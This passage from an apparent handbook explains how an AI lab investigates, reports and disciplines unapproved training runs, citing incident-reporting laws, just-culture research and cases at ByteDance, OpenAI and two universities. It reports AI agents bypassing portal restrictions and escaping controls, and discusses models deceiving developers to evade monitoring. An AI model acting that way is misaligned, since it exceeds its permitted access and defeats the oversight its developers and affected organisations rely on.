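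Most labs could search for unregistered jobs with a single query of the scheduler's log. Reading every colleague's private messages would be a disproportionate response to a missing form.

### Talking to the researcher

The investigator should normally do this work before the interview. The interview can then cover what the logs don't show, mainly what the researcher knew and why she thought she could go ahead. If the search has shown that most of the team skips the register, some of the questions should go to the team's manager.

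The lab should interview the researcher who started the run within a day or two, while people still remember details, and the interviewer should not be the person who will decide on any penalty. The interviewer should ask "How did you come to start this run?", which leaves room for an answer about a supervisor's remark over lunch, rather than "Why did you bypass the register?", which assumes the researcher knew about the register. The interviewer should speak to the supervisor separately, because people who have compared memories tend to agree. The lab should also tell the researcher beforehand how it may use her answers.

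Deciding early who is to blame usually spoils the inquiry. An investigator who has decided the researcher was careless will stop when she finds carelessness, and may never learn that the scheduler would have accepted the same job from anyone.

If a job is still active or weights may have left the lab, somebody should phone the researcher without waiting for all the logs. That call should cover only where the model is and who can access it, leaving her reasons for a later conversation.

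### When the law requires a report

Inside the lab, the owners of the model and data need to know on the first day, as does anyone who has used the run's outputs. Outside reporting depends on much narrower definitions. In AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" must involve a frontier model, meaning one above the law's compute threshold, and fall into one of four categories:

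- Someone accesses, changes or takes the weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

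A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a category for deceptive models that matches California's. New York's deadline is much shorter, however, at 72 hours, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

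The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it to report serious incidents. These include serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that there was an incident, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
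| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident and the risk | 24 hours |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, including removal of model weights | As above | 5 days |
| EU code, death | As above | 10 days |
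| EU code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | As above | 15 days |

If the weekend run was harmless, it meets none of these definitions, because its model is far too small for the two state laws, nobody was hurt and nothing left the lab. A harmless fine-tune of the flagship model usually meets none of them either, even if the flagship is above every threshold.

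The answer may change if a frontier model deceived the lab during the run, because this is the only Californian category of critical safety incident that requires no injury or damage. Only deception by the model counts, so a researcher who lies about her run does not thereby create a critical safety incident.

If the run involved personal data, a data breach law could also apply. Since January 2026, companies doing business in California have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the state's residents, according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The law firm Constangy describes an exception for information that an employee acquired in good faith for the company's purposes, as long as nobody uses or further discloses it without authorisation. This exception might cover a researcher who opened a file of customer records by mistake, but it would not cover one who then put the file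 on a public website.

An unapproved run can also limit what a lab may say in public. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own published frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a lab that has just found an unapproved run on a frontier model can hardly keep claiming in good faith that it approves every such run.

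The deadlines leave little time for a complete inquiry, and California does not require one. Its report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. The investigator should write down when the lab learned each important fact, because that may determine when the reporting period began.

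### A notice that took 84 days

Outsiders may need a warning even when no incident law requires one. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which delivers Australia's health and social payments, and accessed public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia. According to TechSpot, OpenAI gave notice in September and said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records.

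The 84 days could have begun with the breach in June or with OpenAI's discovery of it, if that came soon afterwards. OpenAI would be much more at fault if it knew about the breach for all 84 days, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Either way, Services Australia went almost three months without a warning from OpenAI to check its logs or repair the portal.

OpenAI was much quicker with Hugging Face. It told the company on the day it linked its own agents to the attack, and told the public a day later. Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then, so OpenAI had less to gain by waiting.

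A lab should notify an outside organisation once it has good reason to think that one of its jobs entered that organisation's systems, even if it can't yet explain how. The first notice may contain mistakes, but the lab can correct them later. The lab can delay publication until the organisation has had time to repair any weakness.

### The weekend run with two endings

Suppose the lab's Monday comparison shows that the weekend run has no register entry. The run finished on Saturday morning, so there is nothing to stop. The investigator copies the logs, the script and the 2 gigabytes of weights. She finds that the job read only ordinary text and contacted no outside address, and that nobody except the researcher has opened the output folder. A search of the past three months turns up 11 more unregistered jobs, started by four members of the team.

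On Tuesday she talks to the researcher, who thought the register was only for jobs that used more than one server. The supervisor thought so too. The run doesn't have to be reported to any outside body. The researcher adds a late entry under its real date, and the investigator closes the case that afternoon, after perhaps half a day's work. She tells whoever maintains the register about the other 11 jobs and the misunderstanding, which matter more than the run itself.

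Now suppose the file-access records show that on Sunday the researcher's account copied the weights of the lab's unreleased 200-billion-parameter model to a personal cloud account. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 400 gigabytes, which takes about 53 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A weekly check of the register is far too slow to prevent this.

The investigator calls in security and legal staff and has the researcher's access suspended before anyone contacts her, so that she can't copy or delete anything else. Someone then phones her to ask where the weights are and who can open the account that holds them. The lab has no right to log in to a private account without her consent or a court's help. It should ask her not to delete the files until it has recorded who downloaded or shared them, because deleting them sooner might destroy evidence of other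 copies.

The 15-day reporting deadline in SB 53 may not apply, because under that law taking a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the lab has signed the EU code and the code covers the model, the copying may well count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The lab would then have to report it by Saturday, five days after Monday. It should also check what its published framework promises, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

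The copying still does not prove theft. She may have wanted to work from home and not understood what she was doing, although the lab would need good evidence to accept that. The lab should also re-examine the weekend run, since the small model may have trained on the large one's outputs.

### Recording the case and resuming work

The lab should record the incident in enough detail for other teams to learn from it, which an entry like "researcher reminded of policy" does not allow. The record should explain how the lab found the run, how long it took to find and stop it, which control failed to prevent it and where the outputs went. It should also include the search used to find similar runs, so that other teams can repeat it, and name the person who will test the fix. The version that everyone can read should leave out the researcher's name and any detail that would help someone exploit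 a gap that is still open.

Labs can publish such notes early or wait until they are complete. OpenAI used to collect several cases before reporting them. In September it decided to publish sooner, even before fully fixing a problem, so that other developers could look for the same problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Early notes also suit small internal cases, provided someone corrects them when the facts change.

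The researcher's approved work should continue during the inquiry unless her access is itself a risk. Suspending all of it for weeks would punish her before anyone had established what she did. The unapproved experiment can resume once the lab knows what it touched, has found its outputs and has approved it. She should not have to wait for a new scheduler if she can register her next run by hand.

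After a more dangerous run, the lab also needs to test the repair properly. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its compromised software service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Agents were online again within two days, so the failed attempts were not enough to show that the repair had worked.

Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach also proved insufficient. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would not resume work with tools on its most capable models until it had validated the repair and done more adversarial testing. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

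If the weekend run was harmless, the researcher can start her next experiment on Tuesday afternoon. If she copied the unreleased weights, the lab should not restore her access to them until it has traced every copy it can and decided what to do about her conduct.

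## Deciding on discipline and repair

Once an investigator has established what happened, the lab has to decide what to do about the researcher and about the gap that allowed the unauthorised run. The lab will hear about fewer such runs if it punishes too readily, but careful staff have little reason to keep filling in approval forms if it never punishes anyone.

### Sorting the conduct

The British psychologist James Reason popularised the idea of a "just culture" in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that people report their own mistakes only if they trust their employer not to punish honest ones, but that they lose respect for an employer who tolerates anything.

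Reason proposed a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Did she knowingly break a rule, and if so, was the rule available, workable and easy to understand? Would a comparable colleague have done the same? Does she have a history of unsafe acts?

The question about a comparable colleague is called the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, an aviation psychologist. The person deciding the case imagines someone with the same training and experience in the researcher's place, knowing only what she knew at the time. If that person would probably have started the run too, punishing her achieves little, because the next newcomer will do the same.

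David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, adapted these ideas for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). He later reduced them to three kinds of conduct:

- In an honest error, someone makes a slip or doesn't know better. Marx would console the person and repair whatever led to the error.
- In a risky shortcut, someone chooses to depart from the rule but doesn't see the danger, or wrongly believes the shortcut is justified. Marx would coach the person and remove the incentive for the shortcut.
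- In a reckless act, someone knows that the risk is substantial and unjustifiable and goes ahead anyway. Marx would punish this.

All three depend on what the person knew and chose, so luck should not affect the penalty. Suppose two researchers each leave an untested fine-tune in a shared folder, and a colleague happens to connect one of the models to a customer service tool, where it does harm. Both researchers acted the same way. People find it hard to ignore the outcome in such cases. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that participants judged the same medical decision more harshly when the patient died.

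Labs also need to decide who applies the categories. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that the line between an error and an offence depends on who has the power to draw it. At a lab, that may be a manager who would rather blame a junior researcher than admit that the rule was confusing. The decision should therefore go to someone outside the team who did not run the investigation, and the researcher should be able to appeal.

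A weakness of the substitution test is that it measures whether conduct is normal rather than whether it is acceptable. If a whole team fine-tunes the flagship model without approval, each member may pass the test while the dangerous practice continues. The lab then needs to ask who allowed the practice to become normal.

### A response for each situation

Each of the five histories that may lie behind a missing register entry needs its own response.

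| Situation | Likely category | Response to the researcher | Repair by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the run | No breach | An explanation of any new rule | Write or correct the rule |
| She didn't know the rule | Honest error | An explanation and a late register entry | Improve induction and show the rule when a job starts |
| She relied on informal or assumed approval | Honest error, or a shortcut if she doubted that it counted | Coaching on what counts as permission | Correct the supervisor and accept approval only through the register |
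| She knew the rule and bypassed it | Risky shortcut, or reckless if she saw a serious danger | Coaching or a written warning for a shortcut, restricted access or dismissal for recklessness | Deal with the reason, such as a slow form |
| She meant to do harm or profit privately | Deliberate wrongdoing | Suspended access, then normally dismissal, and possibly legal action | Repair the control and check her approved runs too |

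The fourth row is the hardest to apply. A researcher who skips a slow form for a toy model has taken a shortcut. A researcher is reckless if she gives an unreleased model internet access after a reviewer has told her that its sandbox is broken, even if the model does nothing wrong. People who did not ask because they expected a refusal fall between these two cases. The lab should find out on what grounds they expected to be refused, because someone avoiding a budget decision has taken a smaller risk than someone avoiding a safety decision.

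If the lab restricts a researcher's access, it should restrict only the access she misused. If she recklessly fine-tuned an unreleased model, for example, the lab could suspend her permission to fine-tune such models for three months. Taking away all her GPUs would stop her from working altogether.

Lying to the investigator is a separate offence, and often a worse one than the unauthorised run. A researcher who forgets to record a run on Friday and deletes its log on Monday has made an honest error and then deliberately concealed it. The lab should tell staff this in advance, because people who have made a mistake can be expected to panic.

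### How punishment affects reporting

The best-known evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Edmondson, an organisational researcher, surveyed staff in eight nursing units at two hospitals about leadership and teamwork, while medical investigators recorded drug errors on each unit for six months. She expected the better-run units to have fewer errors, but the investigators detected more in them. The rate of detected errors differed about tenfold between the highest and lowest units.

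Edmondson suspected that staff on the better units were more willing to talk about errors. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. Nurses on the less open units described managers who blamed staff for mistakes.

Edmondson's findings are good evidence that recorded errors depend on how people expect managers to react, but weaker evidence about what a lab would gain by changing its penalties. With only eight units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Nobody assigned managers to units at random, and Edmondson could not measure errors that remained hidden, so the open units may also have made more mistakes.

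Aviation has tried limited immunity on a much larger scale. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly escaped a crash, but airlines had no system for sharing the warning. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the contents. NASA is easier for them to trust than the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because it cannot punish pilots.

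A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a licence suspension, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The violation must be inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule, even when it waives the penalty.

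The system has received well over a million reports, but there is no comparison group to show how many people would have sent without immunity. Denmark allows a before-and-after comparison, because a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most reported errors. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before (Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, 2003). Much of the increase came from controllers reporting a wider range of events. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, the fairer comparison, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The law also made reporting mandatory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

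Adopting the vocabulary of just culture is not enough, because employees learn more from how the last person who owned up was treated than from a policy document. Marc Edwards reported in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (2018) that most of the hospitals he surveyed had adopted just culture, yet fear of punishment remained common among hospital staff.

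None of these studies covers AI labs. A hospital error usually affects a patient, so someone may notice it, but a harmless unregistered run may leave only a line in a log. Labs therefore depend even more than hospitals do on people coming forward.

### The case for firmness

A researcher who waits a day for a reviewer may fall behind a colleague who skips the review. If the colleague finishes first and goes unpunished, the lab has rewarded the breach, and the researcher who waited may resent it. Managers can reduce that resentment by not counting results towards promotion if the experiment skipped a required review, which removes the colleague's advantage without putting anyone's job at risk.

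Penalties can also deter. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. Most unapproved experiments are nothing like crimes, but the finding suggests that a lab should spend more effort on checking jobs against the register than on devising harsher penalties.

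Detection and leniency also work together. Suppose a researcher cares only about the expected penalty. She gains by reporting herself if

r < p × s

where r is the penalty for a breach she reports, s the penalty for one that auditors find and p her chance of being caught. If auditors catch one breach in five and the penalty is 30 days without access to sensitive models, she will come forward only if the penalty for doing so is less than six days. If auditors catch two in five, the limit rises to 12 days. Real people also report because they think they should, or stay silent because they can't predict the penalty, so a published rule may matter more than the exact numbers.

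Insiders who mean harm can exploit leniency by claiming ignorance. A lab can make that claim less believable by displaying the rule whenever someone launches a job and recording that they confirmed it. It should also keep a record of minor cases. Jérôme Kerviel's manager at Société Générale informally reprimanded him in 2005, and Kerviel later made much larger bets. A record of the reprimand would have given his next supervisor a reason to investigate, though it would not have proved fraud.

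### The intern ByteDance dismissed

The harshest known sanctions against a junior person at an AI company followed deliberate interference with other people's work. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In an internal notice that November, quoted in 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company accused him of writing and altering code to attack a research project's training jobs in June and July. It said he did this because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance also informed his university and two industry integrity alliances.

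Online rumours put the damage at 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

ByteDance at first left further discipline to the university. A company insider told 申妈的朋友圈 that ByteDance decided to sue because Tian kept denying responsibility and blamed another intern. The company asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the court rejected both demands and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

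It is unclear whether Tian must forfeit his wages as well as pay the 500,000 yuan. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he must make the payment and forfeit all his pay, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs.

The accounts of what he did also differ. Tian now admits stopping another intern's programs, but only about five times in roughly ten days, and says that intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs. Three named former colleagues back a document alleging that he disrupted two projects over four months and sat in on meetings where the team tried to find the fault. They say the team found altered code on one machine on 30 July 2024, and that the login records showed only its owner and Tian on it. ByteDance's notice mentions only two months. A lab has to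 settle such differences from the logs before deciding on discipline, because ten days of interference and four months of it call for different penalties.

Even by his own account, Tian intended to stop someone else's work, so his case is a poor model for punishing a researcher who only runs an unregistered experiment of her own. The case also suggests that heavy sanctions may deter less than they seem to. 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that investors had put nearly $30 million into his start-up by October 2026, and that he acknowledged the attention had helped the business.

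### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The dispute concerns how they handled information, and nobody has accused them of running an unapproved experiment. The case shows what may happen when a lab imposes its heaviest penalty and keeps the details private.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI investigated three researchers it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a messaging app. A week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny sharing confidential information,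 and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went beyond what the three had described. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics.

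Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give a different explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by all three, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

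Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

If the letter is complete, Wang made an honest mistake and reported it at once, and Korbak was working under rules that OpenAI was still writing. If OpenAI is right, the three did something more serious that neither side has described. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either.

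An employer has legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, but the silence has a drawback. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but employees can have this fear without proof of retaliation if they are unsure what is allowed. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by publishing the rule without discussing the people involved. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems, it told employees that they could share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

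On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three former employees said critically that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. By the end of November OpenAI did not appear to have explained the alleged misconduct further. It had also said little publicly in 2024, when it reportedly dismissed two researchers over leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

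### Two university experiments

Two academic projects come closer to a small experiment in scale and purpose, though both involved outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

In 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his supervisor, Kangjie Lu, tested whether they could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Under false names, they sent its maintainers a few patches that looked like small fixes. They said they stepped in before anyone could merge the flawed code. They had not consulted their ethics board beforehand. The board later decided that the work was not research on human subjects.

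In April 2021 another student in Lu's group sent in patches that a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, believed were a second experiment. The group said they were unrelated to the first. Kroah-Hartman barred contributions from the whole university, and volunteers rechecked the university's earlier contributions. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported that 39 of the 435 needed fixing and that most of the others were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The ban was the most visible penalty, and it also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the study.

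Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without the disclosure that the forum's rules required. In some comments the AI assumed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. A faculty ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding.

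After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, the university formally warned the principal investigator, who was the senior person responsible, and did not name any junior members of the team. It also promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee had seen the problem in advance but could not make anyone act on its advice. A lab has the same weakness if its scheduler doesn't enforce the conditions that reviewers set on a run.

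There are only four cases here, and they became public because they were unusual, so they don't show that companies punish junior people while universities punish senior ones.

### Keeping discipline from becoming retaliation

An unapproved experiment can produce a finding that the lab does not want to hear. Suppose a safety researcher runs an unregistered evaluation, finds that the flagship model deceives its testers, and reports this to her director. The lab may have a good reason to correct her for not registering the evaluation, but it may also want to silence her because of what she found.

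California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate when such an employee reports, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

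SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover a junior researcher in pretraining, because managing safety incidents is not her job. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any role who tell a government body or a superior about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws protect the researcher's report, but she may still be disciplined for the unregistered evaluation. Under SB 53, however, if she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A lab would find it very difficult to prove this if it had ignored 50 other unregistered evaluations.

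The best safeguard is to ask how the lab treated, or would treat, someone who broke the same rule and never complained. Before imposing a serious penalty, the decision-maker should compare it with earlier cases and check whether the researcher has recently raised a concern. If she has, someone outside both her reporting line and the group she criticised should review the decision. She should receive the allegation in writing, with the rule and the date it took effect, and have time to answer. Korbak and his colleagues say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, giving them to the three in writing would have removed one ground for suspicion.

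The lab should handle her finding separately from her conduct, because whether the model deceives testers doesn't depend on whether she filled in the form.

### The supervisor's share

Supervisors decide which rules people follow in practice. When a supervisor says "just run it", that is in effect an instruction, even if it contradicts the policy, and a newcomer who obeys is less to blame than the supervisor. A supervisor who has watched the team skip the register for a year shares the responsibility, even if he said nothing.

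Tian told a podcast that colleagues at ByteDance had complained to the team leader about the other intern and that the problem went unresolved, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). This is his own version, and it would not excuse sabotage. But if it is accurate, the leader missed a chance to settle the dispute before anyone touched another person's code.

Blaming the newest employee, as an xAI co-founder did after the first change to Grok's prompt, overlooks the person who granted unchecked access. The lab should ask the supervisor what he knew, what he could have learned from a quick look at the scheduler's log, and whether he set a deadline that staff could meet only by skipping review. Coaching is enough if he gave informal approval in good faith, but if he told juniors to hide jobs, he should receive a heavier penalty than they do.

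A junior researcher may be afraid to say that her supervisor approved the run. The investigator can reduce the risk to her by first looking for written messages and asking the whole team how they usually get permission. Supervisors also need a fair hearing, because a researcher in trouble may remember a vague remark as approval.

### A limited amnesty

A lab that introduces a run register will have a backlog of unrecorded experiments, some of which may have left altered models in shared folders. Inviting the people who ran these experiments to come forward is likely to uncover more of them than making threats, because many of those people never knew they had broken a rule.

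The lab could model an amnesty on the aviation scheme, giving staff 30 days to report past runs with no penalty for errors or for shortcuts that did no serious harm. Each person would have to say where the data and weights went and hand over or delete the copies as instructed. The amnesty would not cover sabotage, theft, deliberate concealment from investigators, or conduct that the lab was already investigating. Staff should send reports to someone who doesn't decide on promotions.

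Suppose a lab had 15 unapproved runs and its audits found three. If the lab set aside a month for people to report the other 12, and those behind half of them came forward, it would know about nine runs and could check whether anyone had reused their outputs. The response rate is a guess, but learning of even one hidden fine-tune of the flagship model might justify the month.

Before asking staff to report past unauthorised experiments under an amnesty, the lab should tell them what it can't promise. It can't waive a duty to notify a regulator or an outside victim, and a report may start a legal deadline. Repeated amnesties would teach people to wait for the next one, so the lab should offer only one, for a limited period. After that, it can keep a standing rule that prompt self-reporting reduces the penalty.

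### The decision on the weekend run

The investigator found that the weekend run was harmless and that the researcher and her supervisor had both misunderstood which jobs belonged in the register. The researcher's answers matched the logs.

Her team had run other unregistered jobs, so a colleague in her position would probably have done the same, and the decision-maker classes the run as an honest error. The researcher gets an explanation of the rule rather than a warning, and she keeps her access. Her supervisor gets coaching because knowing the rule was part of his job, and he has until Friday to correct what he told the team. The person in charge of the register rewrites the sentence that misled them and sets the scheduler to reject unregistered jobs. A week later, someone from another team submits an unregistered test job to check whether the scheduler rejects it.

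If she starts another unregistered run on Wednesday because the form is tedious, she has taken a shortcut, and a written warning would be fair. If old messages show that she knew the rule all along and disguised the weekend job under a colleague's project name, the lab should formally warn her and temporarily restrict her access for concealing it, even though the model was harmless.

If she had copied the unreleased model's weights to her personal cloud account, her explanation would matter much more. If the lab had trained her on handling weights and she had clicked past a system warning, wanting to work from home would not excuse the copying. The lab could then reasonably dismiss her for recklessness, even if nobody else had opened the files. If she had tried to sell them, the lab should also go to the police.

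In the harmless case, the lab tells the team on Wednesday what the rule means and how the scheduler will change. The message leaves out the researcher's name, although everyone on such a small team will know whose run it was. The supervisor can make that easier for her by first saying that he had misunderstood the rule too.
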